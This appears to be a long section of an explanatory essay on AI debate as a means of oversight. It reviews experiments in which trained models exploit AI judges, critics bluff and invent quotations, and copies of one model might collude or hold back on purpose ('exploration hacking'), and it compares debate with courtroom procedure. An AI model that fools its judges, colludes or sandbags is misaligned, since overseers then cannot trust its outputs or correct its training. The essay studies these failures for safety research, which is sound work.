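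| Judge | Ranks right above wrong | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 16.1% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 26.5% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 28.2% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 26.8% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 44.9% | 99% |

Better judges were generally harder to exploit, but the trained models exploited all of them. The second and third judges started out almost equally good but ended ten points apart. Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong answers, written fluently. The best judge accepted one in which every step was right except the final addition.

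With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the share of test answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Wang also trained both models with rewards for correct answers. The larger one improved by 5.4 percentage points, more than it had with any judge, but the smaller one didn't clearly improve, so the judges aren't the only reason it failed to learn more mathematics. The judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning, and Wang ran each pairing only two to four times, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

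Tests on a fixed set of answers can also hide differences between judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring an answer and others didn't. This training greatly narrowed the gap in how closely the two kinds agreed with the large model, but they still had very different effects when they supplied the rewards for training other models. Models trained against the judges that didn't reason received increasing rewards from them while the large model's scores for those models fell.

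Models trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from the large model, which the researchers used as a substitute for the truth, by learning to write outputs that deceive AI judges. The large model could therefore be exploited too. One of the trained models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on creative writing.

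Even a judge that has the correct answer may not stay reliable. The verifier models in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) are given the correct answer to a math problem and only have to decide whether another answer is equivalent to it. According to Wang, who cites this work, models in training still exploited the more accurate verifiers, especially after the verifiers were fine-tuned (trained further).

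### The same judge with and without a critic

In a post about their August 2026 study at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues say they suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else prevents it. Their study tested whether a critic trained alongside the proposer could prevent this.

A single model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The proposer's reward was *r*, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The trained model soon became better at the problems than the judge.

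Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on new problems rose and then fell. Kenton and colleagues found that it had learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

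With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. Accuracy peaked slightly higher and then levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% |
| Ground truth | 77.30% |

Kenton and colleagues treat training on the ground truth as an approximate ceiling. It scored 77.30, compared with 72.63 for training without a critic and 74.74 for training with one. The critic therefore added 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points, which is the "45% of the gap" they report.

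That percentage is uncertain because it comes from only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the ground truth. If the ceiling were one point higher, the critic would have recovered 37% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

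The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. Each peak is the highest accuracy in a run, and the researchers could find it only because they had an answer key. A developer without one would see the reward rising and couldn't tell that accuracy had started to fall. With a critic, stopping training somewhat late lowers accuracy only a little.

The two sets of runs are hard to compare step by step because the model probably learned more slowly in the two-player runs. The researchers made each update a quarter of the usual size to keep training stable, and only about half of the training examples taught the model to write solutions. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because the proposer reached a higher peak with the critic and had roughly stopped improving by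 40% of the way through training.

A model that learns to exploit the judge on one problem may also do so easily on others. A model trained on the ground truth did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones, but this gap was smaller for models trained against the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes across many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

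### Which parts of debate mattered in training?

In preliminary runs, the researchers tried critics that didn't learn, and also tried allowing draws. The results were no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse, so they conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's experiment seems to contradict this, since ordinary untrained critics provided most of the benefit there. But that group selected among solutions the proposer had already written, so the proposer couldn't gradually learn how to get past a particular critic. During training, it can learn to get past a critic that doesn't change.

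Letting the judge compare two solutions didn't help either. When the judge saw two attempts at the same problem and rewarded the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one attempt at a time. On the reading questions, two separately written cases were nearly as useful as a debate, but those cases defended opposite answers. Two attempts by the same model can contain the same persuasive mistake, and neither points out what is wrong with the other.

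The opposed rewards also changed the critic's behaviour. Its default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and criticising only errors that affected the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Training a critic that may agree, like the one Elasky and colleagues tested, would therefore require changing the rewards as well as the prompt.

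Even when the prompt told the proposer to give a wrong answer, training also brought its accuracy close to the usual peak, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test and leave tests of models that have learned to misbehave for future work.

The number of turns the debate needed depended on the judge. With the standard judge, letting the proposer reply to the critic did not help in preliminary runs. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. This judge did worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also reply. Training against the weakened judge with a reply led to almost the same accuracy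 as training against the standard judge without a reply.

The transcripts from the weakened judge's debates are less encouraging, because the critic bluffed, sometimes by inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. The proposer also used emphatic and accusatory language in its reply. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics after the reply, perhaps because it then had conflicting claims to check. Replies therefore helped in training, as Elasky and colleagues had suggested they might, but only when the judge was inaccurate and not very good at checking.

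### When the critic exploits the judge

A trained critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of its critiques. The critiques grew longer, and because the judge was biased towards long texts, the critic soon won on almost every problem. They report in their post that accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even with these limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and called minor faults catastrophic.

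The critic has a built-in advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. So the judge in their successful runs stayed reliable because of a trained critic and a rule that limited the critic, not because the judge itself resisted exploitation.

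They contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one. But after about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts in the longest debates became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly. With a stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the critic no longer made a clear difference to the proposer's accuracy.

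The gains in this experiment are preliminary. They come from one run of each protocol, and Wells and colleagues had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the single proposer's prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that their own model still had a lot to learn, whereas the starting model in this experiment could already solve most of the problems, and Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning.

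The proposer can improve even while the judge gets worse, as long as right solutions earn higher rewards than wrong ones. The figures below are invented, and the third column assumes that half of the solutions are right.

| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | Extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 70% | 0.40 |
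| Critic exploits the judge | 30% | 5% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Proposer exploits the judge | 85% | 90% | 47.5% | −0.05 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer still gets more reward for being right than for being wrong. Wells and colleagues seem to have observed roughly this. In the third row, the proposer gets no reward whatever it does, so it can't learn any mathematics from the reward. DeepMind's runs without word limits probably came close to this. The last row is the most dangerous because wrong solutions get more reward than correct ones.

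A hostile critic is therefore a relatively safe source of error as long as it weakens the case for wrong solutions more than for right ones. It might not always do so, because some right solutions are long and hard to follow, and these could be easier to attack than a short, plausible mistake.

The DeepMind study also found that it is hard to train a critic to defend the truth. The researchers kept the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic whenever the judge's verdict matched the answer key, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well when it was rewarded for that directly, so a lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to stick with its first verdict.

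The task may be part of the difficulty. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution can contain a faulty step and still end with the right number. Exposing a faulty step therefore doesn't settle whether the answer is right, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In theory, it only has to check one small claim.

### Varying the strength of optimisation

A 2026 experiment with images let researchers choose how hard an adviser tried to exploit the judge, which they can't do in a language model's training run. It adapted an experiment from the original debate proposal, in which a judge classifies a picture after seeing only a small part of it. Here the judge, a small neural network, saw four of the picture's 36 squares. A lone adviser, which could see the whole picture, chose a label, such as the digit 7, and then the squares that best supported it.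 In the debates, an opponent chose two of the four squares and tried to make the judge doubt the label.

The researchers varied how carefully the players picked their squares. At the weakest setting, a player picked at random. At intermediate settings, it ranked its options by how well they would persuade the judge and picked at random from the best few. At the strongest setting, it always picked the best one. The researchers ran the experiment on six sets of pictures, with a judge that had learned only from randomly chosen squares.

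As the lone adviser became stronger, its labels became less accurate on all six sets, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. It had found rare combinations of squares that made the judge confident in a wrong label. Accuracy in the debates changed little, ending between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher. At full strength, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than the lone adviser.

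But debate hardly improved on the weakest setting, in which squares are chosen at random and the adviser gives the label that the judge would favour on average over all possible views of the picture. Even at its best, debate beat this average by less than three points. The opponent mostly kept the adviser away from misleading views and did little to help the judge find informative ones, which is less than the theory of debate predicts.

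Strengthening only the opponent made the adviser's labels slightly more accurate on nearly all the sets, but it made the judge's own classifications less accurate. Wells and colleagues saw a similar result in language models, where the proposer improved and the judge got worse.

The researchers then trained the judge too, using the squares the players chose and the correct labels. Once the judge could also see the adviser's label, debate no longer had a clear advantage. On handwritten digits, the lone adviser was right 94.4% of the time and the versions of debate between 88% and 94%. On the altered clothing pictures that suited debate best, the adviser was right 75.5% of the time and the best version of debate 76.2%.

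In this setting, the opponent was useful mainly because the judge was exploitable, and training the judge removed most of the need for an opponent. But that training requires correct labels, which developers don't have for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for. The pictures are also a poor test of argument, because the players could only reveal squares and couldn't explain anything to the judge or do any of its reasoning.

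### What two-sided training still assumes

Opposed rewards help only if both models try to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and to train them in a way that discourages collusion from the beginning.

Suppose the proposer and the critic, which are copies of one model, are both trying to convince the judge of the same falsehood. The critic makes a weak objection and gets a reward of 0.1, when a strong one would have gotten 0.9. Training would normally correct this, but only if the critic sometimes tries the strong objection. If it never does, the collusion can continue no matter how large the reward for a strong objection is.

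Deliberately holding back in this way is called exploration hacking. It is one of the main gaps in a safety case that UK AISI sketched in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is about an AI system trained through debate that does AI research inside a company. The system works in a data centre without an outside connection, which the company resets after each task. The argument has four parts:

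1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both play this well, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the debates and the training continue.
4. The system can't do serious harm with so few errors.

The fourth part depends on the setting. If the system takes 500 actions per task and 1% of them are bad, it takes about five bad actions per task. This is tolerable if sabotaging the research would require 50, but not if one is enough. UK AISI therefore limits the argument to low-stakes uses, where a few mistakes can't cause much damage, and assumes that every mistake is as harmful as it could be.

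In the third part, UK AISI keeps the debates going during use, because a model might behave well in training and differently afterwards. In the DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. So even if an opponent is necessary for training, whether it is still necessary during use depends on how much the developer trusts the model to keep behaving as it did in training.

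For the second part, UK AISI needs an answer to the obfuscated arguments problem, and it relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires stable arguments. It also needs good human input, because the judge in training would be a model that imitates people. People have to be right about the small questions they decide, and the model has to imitate them accurately. Random mistakes in either should average out over many debates, but systematic ones won't. The model could also collude with the system it is judging.

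The DeepMind experiment provides little evidence about human input, because an AI model judged every debate. Kenton and colleagues expect it to become normal for AI judges to provide the rewards while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The quality of human judgment would then matter most in the audits, and a person auditing a long debate could face the same difficulties as a person judging one.

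UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking. One of its ideas is to keep the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the critic still can't reduce the proposer's reward, the proposer probably wasn't relying on a weak opponent. But a colluding critic could hold back during this test, just as it could during the original training. UK AISI suggests combining such tests with methods that examine a model's internal workings, and it considers the overall argument not very strong with current techniques.

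## How do the judging conditions differ from a court's?

Courts have long settled disputes by hearing two opposing sides, so they are an obvious source of evidence about debate. Kenton and colleagues liken the critic in their training experiment to a defence attorney. How well such comparisons hold depends on why courts hear both parties and whether a debate's judge works under similar conditions.

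Legal scholars distinguish adversarial from inquisitorial procedure. In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence, and the judge decides on that basis. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge directs the inquiry and helps produce the evidence. Adversarial procedure prevails in the Anglo-American common law tradition, and inquisitorial procedure in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, though no existing system is purely adversarial (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022, *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*). Parisi treats the choice between the two as a continuous scale in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*. In civil cases, the two differ less than their names suggest. Even in "inquisitorial" systems, the parties present most of the evidence, while the judge steers them with requests and questions (Emons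 and Fluet, 2009, *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*).

Most debate experiments are near the adversarial end of this scale, because the judge reads what the debaters choose to write. Single-prover protocols, in which the judge picks clauses at random and has people check them, are closer to an inquiry run by the judge.

### Why two parties might inform a judge better than an investigator

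*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure does better even if the investigator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when neither side has proved its case.

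In a much simpler case, a seller claims that some goods left the warehouse undamaged, and the buyer denies it. Half of such claims are true, so the table follows 100 disputes with a true claim and 100 with a false one. Each party can prove its case only when it is right, and even then only some of the time. If neither party proves its case, the arbitrator who hears them rules against the one who was more likely to have proof. The investigator finds the truth 70% of the time and otherwise guesses.

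| Procedure | Seller can prove a true claim | Buyer can disprove a false claim | Disputes without proof | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears parties with unequal evidence | 90% | 50% | 10 true, 50 false | 10 |
| Hears parties with equal evidence | 70% | 70% | 30 true, 30 false | 30 |
| Investigates alone | – | – | 30 true, 30 false | 30 |

In the top row, a seller with a true claim would nearly always have proved it, so a seller who proves nothing is probably wrong. In the middle row, the lack of proof isn't evidence for or against the claim, and the arbitrator would have done just as well investigating alone. This fits the explanation in Shin (1996), an earlier version of the work, that improving one party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's does not.

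The arbitrator in this example is a sound checker, because neither party can pass off a false proof as real. But the arbitrator also has to know how likely each party was to have proof, and draw the right conclusion when a party presents none.

In their 1999 paper *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for having two sides, based on the effort of finding evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the model. A decision-maker can move in one of two directions or keep the status quo, and wants to know the evidence for each direction. The decision-maker sees and understands any evidence that is found, and nobody can forge or conceal it. However, a contract can tie payment only to the decision, not to the evidence, because outsiders can verify the decision more easily.

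Suppose a company might raise a price, lower it or leave it alone, and a search for evidence for either change succeeds 40% of the time. If the company pays one researcher whenever the price changes, a single search gives a 40% chance of payment. Searching for both kinds of evidence gives a 48% chance, because the company leaves the price alone if both searches succeed. The second search takes as much work as the first but adds only eight percentage points. If each search succeeded at least half the time, the second wouldn't improve the researcher's chances.

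Now suppose the company hires two researchers and pays each only if the price moves in that researcher's direction. Searching raises each researcher's chance of payment from zero to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, assuming the other also searches. The incentive for the second search is therefore three times as strong as it is for the lone researcher. This is true even if the judge never misreads evidence, so better judging doesn't remove this reason for having a second side.

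Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, assume a much worse judge, a jury that starts with a bias and treats the evidence as a random sample, although the parties have selected it. In their idealised model, this jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

The two parties' selection of evidence can cancel out. Suppose the true damages in a case are £100,000, and honest experts' estimates fall evenly between £50,000 and £150,000. Each party commissions the same number of reports and shows the jury only the one most favourable to its side. The jury takes the midpoint of the two estimates, which on average is £100,000.

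| Reports commissioned | Claimant shows | Defendant shows | Jury awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant 4, defendant none | £130,000 | Nothing | £130,000 |
| Claimant 4, defendant 4 | £130,000 | £70,000 | £100,000 |
| Claimant 19, defendant 4 | £145,000 | £70,000 | £107,500 |

When the parties are equally matched, the jury doesn't need to be sceptical, because the biases from each side's selection of estimates cancel out. They cancel only because misleading estimates are equally common in both directions. If experts made large overestimates more often than large underestimates, the midpoint between the two sides' estimates would be too high, even with equally matched parties.

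A later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), compares a court that relies on each party's most favourable evidence with an investigator who uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral. Neither procedure is always better, which makes the case for adversarial procedure look less general.

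### When winning depends on effort

Some economists are more worried that the parties' efforts cancel out and leave the judge no wiser. Guerra and colleagues model a trial as an auction in which each side pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. The side that is in the right gets a head start, which represents the evidence the judge finds independently. The larger the head start, the more inquisitorial the system. With damages of £100,000, the model gives these results:

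| Head start from the judge's own inquiry | Total spent by both sides | Rightful party wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | 50% |
| £50,000 | £50,000 | 62.5% |
| £80,000 | £20,000 | 82% |

If neither party starts with an advantage, the two together spend as much on the case as the damages are worth, and each is equally likely to win. The odds are also even in a debate between equally skilled AI models if the judge can't check anything. In both cases, the judge can do better than chance only if the side that is right has some advantage. The litigation model can't be used to show that investigating judges are more accurate, though, because it assumes that their findings always favour the right party.

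In the accompanying laboratory experiment, participants spent less on litigation under the more inquisitorial rules, and careful defendants won more often. In AI oversight, a second debater similarly adds computing time, some of which goes into answering arguments that exist only because there is an opponent.

### What happened when people acted as judges

Guerra and colleagues summarise the main laboratory experiments that directly compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. In a 1972 experiment by Thibaut and colleagues, two people presented the facts in the adversarial version and one person did so in the inquisitorial version. Decision-makers' pretrial bias had less effect when they heard two presenters. This resembles the comparison between debate and consultancy, and the human judges of Carro and colleagues also corrected more mistaken beliefs than they acquired when they read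 debates. The AI judge that Carro and colleagues instructed to hold a false belief did not correct more mistaken beliefs than it acquired.

In 2000, Block and colleagues tested how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures uncover a hidden fact. The adversarial judge stayed passive while the parties controlled the evidence. The inquisitorial judge ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses with an interest in the outcome. The party who should lose, called "Mr. Wrong", always knew something that would discredit his own case.

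- When only Mr. Wrong knew about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions.
- When "Mr. Right" had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts.

An opponent helped when he had some idea of where to look. The judges were ordinary participants, and the experiment measured their accuracy after the proceedings but not how accurate they would have been unaided.

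The judges also reasoned less well than Shin's theory requires. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) looked at cases in which the decisive fact never came out. The participants did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin's model predicts, and a burden of proof helps only if the judge draws them. Adversarial judges were also more inclined to split the money equally. In a 2004 analysis of the same experiment, Block and Parker found that inquisitorial judges were more accurate in these cases.

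An experiment with expert witnesses gave more support to competition. Boudreau and McCubbins reported in 2008 that two competing experts told the truth and that the people judging them made better decisions. Together, these experiments support having a second side under particular conditions, which differ in several ways between a courtroom and an AI debate.

### Who has the evidence

In a lawsuit, each party usually has documents and witnesses that the other lacks, whereas in most debate experiments both debaters read the same text. The results of Block and colleagues suggest that this helps debate, because the honest debater can see what the other is hiding instead of having only a clue to it. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, human judges could ask a lone consultant anything they liked, but they often failed to get a dishonest one to reveal the decisive passage.

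The comparison becomes less favourable when one model has done work that the other hasn't seen. An agent that has spent a day rewriting a company's software may know which tests it skipped. A fresh copy of the same model won't know unless the developer gives it the agent's logs. If the copy doesn't have them, the agent is in the same position as Mr. Wrong with a secret. A judge who can inspect the work may then learn more than one who waits for an uninformed opponent to object.

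*Advocates* also assumes that agents dislike searching for evidence and must be paid to do it. An AI model has no salary and doesn't dislike searching, but training reinforces a search only if it leads to more reward. That reward depends on the judge's verdict, much as the payment in the economic model depends on the decision. Training therefore gives a lone adviser with an assigned side little incentive to look for evidence against its answer. An open consultant has more incentive, because it can search first and then argue for the side with the better case. It can also leave out evidence it found for the other side, which the agents in the economic model can't do.

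When the evidence is a short story that both models have already read, searching it takes almost no effort, so the need to search is a weak reason to have an opponent. It is a stronger reason when the evidence is a large body of computer code, where someone has to decide to keep looking.

### Lawyers of different quality and copies of one model

Rich litigants can buy more evidence and better lawyers. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) find that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits what they spend on investigation. This can lead to large inequalities, so a state that controls all investigative spending may do better.

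Debaters in self-play have the same abilities, and the developer can give them the same computing budget. This matches the row in the damages example where each party commissions four reports. Equality removes the familiar objection that adversarial courts favor the side with more skill or resources, and so makes debate look better than the courtroom record would suggest.

But opposing lawyers are also different people with different training and blind spots, and they normally work for different firms. A copy of the proposer tends to miss what the proposer missed. If both parties in the damages example hired the same expert and she always forgot the same item, their selections would not cancel out.

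Copies of one model might also share a goal. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies how a decision-maker should consult interested parties who may coordinate beforehand. If their interests conflict, consulting them in public, one after the other, is efficient and resists collusion. If their interests are fairly well aligned, public consultation is neither efficient nor resistant to collusion, and no private arrangement is both. Debate is public in this sense, since each model sees and answers the other's statements. In court, the lawyers' clients create the conflict before the trial starts. In debate, the rewards are supposed to create it, but two copies with a shared goal could ignore the rewards, at least until training corrected them.

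### Penalties for lying

A witness who lies under oath can go to prison. Lawyers don't testify, but under Rule 3.3(a)(1) of the American Bar Association's model rules, they may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and they must correct an earlier false statement if it was material (ABA, *Candor in Context*, 2016).

Costs of this kind can partly substitute for an opponent. Emons and Fluet model a claimant and a defendant who both know the correct damages and can exaggerate, but pay more the further they depart from the truth, for example because experts charge more for bigger distortions. Suppose the arbiter expects damages of 100 and giving evidence costs at least 5. A claimant who is owed about 106.1 will claim 107. The arbiter understands the claimant's incentive to exaggerate and awards 106.1. In this equilibrium, only the party favoured by the facts gives evidence,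 and neither does when the correct damages are close to what the arbiter expected.

The arbiter can correct the claim because exaggerating a figure to 107 costs a different amount from honestly reporting 107. For a language model, inventing a convincing figure takes about as much effort as reporting a true one. A debater who lies loses reward only if the judge notices, usually with the opponent's help, and gains reward if the lie works. In court, some of the pressure to be honest comes from outside the contest, so the success of courts with two advocates gives too optimistic a picture of debate. A tool that checks quotations restores part of that outside pressure, but only for quotations.

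The weak penalties also make a lone AI adviser less trustworthy than a lone lawyer, so they are not a reason to drop the opponent.

### Rules of evidence and burdens of proof

Courts restrict what the parties may use to persuade. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk that it will unfairly prejudice, confuse or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 404 restricts evidence about a person's character. Both rules are based on the assumption that skilled advocates could exploit jurors.

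Cross-examination also needs limits. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the other side has withheld something. They find that this makes the court's decisions worse unless there are appropriate safeguards. The critics in the training experiments that learned to attack every solution are a similar case.

Most AI debates have only a few rules, such as a word limit and a ban on unmarked quotations, so how well courts cope with rhetoric is a poor guide to how well a debate's judge will. But developers can change their rules much faster than courts can. They can enforce a rule with software, see within days which tricks still work and change the rule, as DeepMind did when it limited the length of critiques.

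Courts also decide in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The party making a claim in a civil case normally has to prove it, and the prosecutor in a criminal case has to meet a higher standard. The judge in an experimental debate usually picks the more convincing side. This wastes information when one side could have proved its case more easily, as the warehouse example shows.

The same problem arises in the contract example, where a judge should rule for Alice if Bob names no harmful clause, even if her speech was dull. The theoretical protocols build in this burden of proof, but a judge who compares how persuasive the two speeches are overall may not apply it. A developer could set the burden according to which mistake does more harm and require the proposer to convince the judge to a high standard before anyone runs its code.

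### One verdict and thousands of rewards

A court's verdict settles one dispute. The loser can often appeal, and a higher court may correct any mistake. Lawyers learn from past verdicts, but each sees relatively few cases and also learns from other sources.

Random errors are less serious in training than in court, because a training verdict matters for how it changes the model's later behavior. If a judge gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong, one court case in ten ends in an injustice. A model trained on the same verdicts receives an average reward of 0.9 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, so training still strongly favors right answers.

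A judge's predictable errors are more serious in training than in court, as Wang's experiments showed. A trick that fools a judge in 1% of ordinary cases may cause little trouble in a court where few lawyers know about it, but a model that finds the trick can use it in every case. In training, nobody appeals when the judge rejects the right answer. Developers could have a stronger judge review a sample of the verdicts, but the model would already have learned from the rest. Because courts need accuracy rather than resistance to exploitation, experience with them provides little evidence about the kind of judge that training needs.

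### Testing the judge

After most trials, nobody finds out for certain whether the verdict was right. DNA evidence has exposed some wrongful convictions, but it can't show how often courts are wrong overall or whether another procedure would have done better. The long survival of adversarial courts is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

Developers can test an AI judge on thousands of questions with known answers. They can give it each question once with one adviser and once with two, reset it in between, and count the errors. No court can retry a case before the same jury with its memory of the first trial erased. Where such tests are possible, they make the analogy with courts largely unnecessary. They can't cover questions without known answers, and for those the legal evidence adds a little to what experiments on easier questions show.

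### A right to be heard

There are reasons besides accuracy to hear both parties. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the selection and presentation of the evidence. They argued that people in a dispute prefer procedures in which a neutral third party makes the decision but each side controls how its own case is presented. Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003) reports that experimental subjects invariably preferred adversarial procedures when given the choice, whatever their own country used.

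The law also gives people a right to be heard before a court decides against them, whether or not they have anything new to say. Even if a judge would certainly have reached the correct verdict after hearing only one side, the other party could fairly complain about being left out.

A person who loses in court can complain of not being heard. Nobody has that complaint when a judge in an AI debate chooses Bali over Alaska or rejects a program for having a bug. Part of the case for two sides in court therefore doesn't apply to AI oversight, and a developer may drop the second debater if the verdicts and the training turn out equally well without it. But if the question is whether to refuse someone a loan or a visa, the applicant may have a right to be heard. A debate between two copies of a model doesn't satisfy that right, because neither copy speaks for the applicant.

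### What the law does when one side is missing

Courts sometimes have to decide after hearing only one party, for example when someone needs an emergency order before the opponent can be reached. These *ex parte* hearings are the closest legal equivalent of consultancy. Although the judge is usually an experienced professional, the law doesn't let the lone advocate behave as in an ordinary trial.

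In a contested case, a lawyer generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that hurt the client, because the opponent is there to find them. The official comment published by North Dakota Courts describes the advocate's task as presenting the client's case "with persuasive force", subject to a duty of candour. Even with an opponent present, North Dakota's lawyers must tell the court about directly adverse legal authority in that jurisdiction if they know of it and opposing counsel hasn't disclosed it.

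When the opponent is absent, a lawyer's duty of disclosure extends to facts. Under the ABA's Model Rule 3.3(d), quoted in *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, "a lawyer shall inform the tribunal of all material facts known to the lawyer" that it needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". The ABA book explains that the judge otherwise depends wholly on the lawyer who appears and must still consider the absent party's position as far as possible. States adopt the model rules with their own changes. The version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch keeps the word "material", while North Dakota's requires disclosure of all facts that would enable an informed decision.

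A developer could give a lone AI adviser the same instruction. The rule works on lawyers partly because they can lose their licence, and because the absent party may later discover what they left out. An adviser in training loses nothing by hiding a fact that nobody finds. The developer could create a similar risk by training the adviser on documents whose adverse facts the developer already knows, and lowering the reward when the adviser omits one. This would test candour about those facts, but the adviser might be less candid about others. The duty also covers only what the lawyer knows, so it doesn't require the lawyer to search for adverse facts, as an opponent would have reason to do.

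The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) has a more lasting version of the problem. It reviews government requests for secret surveillance, so the targets can't object. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) quotes President Obama's summary of the concern that a judge who "only hears one side of the story" may favour security too much and liberty too little. According to the same paper, Congress responded with the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which lets the court appoint an outside adviser (an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court) whenever it considers this appropriate.

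The Act goes further when an application presents a "novel or significant interpretation of the law". The court then "shall appoint" an adviser unless it finds that this would not be appropriate, according to the provision quoted in a FISC (2019) order. Advisers must have legal or technical expertise and be eligible for access to classified information. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, says on its page *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* that the law requires at least five people to be available for the role and that the courts had designated twelve as of 2023.

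In 2018, for example, the court that reviews the FISC's decisions appointed the law professor Laura Donohue as such an adviser and invited her to file a brief of up to 30 pages within 45 days (FISCR, 2018). The parties had the same page limit. After the last opening brief, she and the parties had ten days to file replies of up to ten pages.

The adviser has access to the court and a chance to reply, but the orders don't make her success depend on the government losing. She is closer to the critic described by Elasky and colleagues, who may agree with the proposer, than to a debater with an assigned side. Congress required an adviser only for applications likely to raise a new or important question of law. An AI developer could likewise save most of the cost of a second model by using one only in the cases that need it, if the judge can recognise them. A model advising the judge alone would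 have an incentive to make a difficult case look routine if it were trying to avoid scrutiny.
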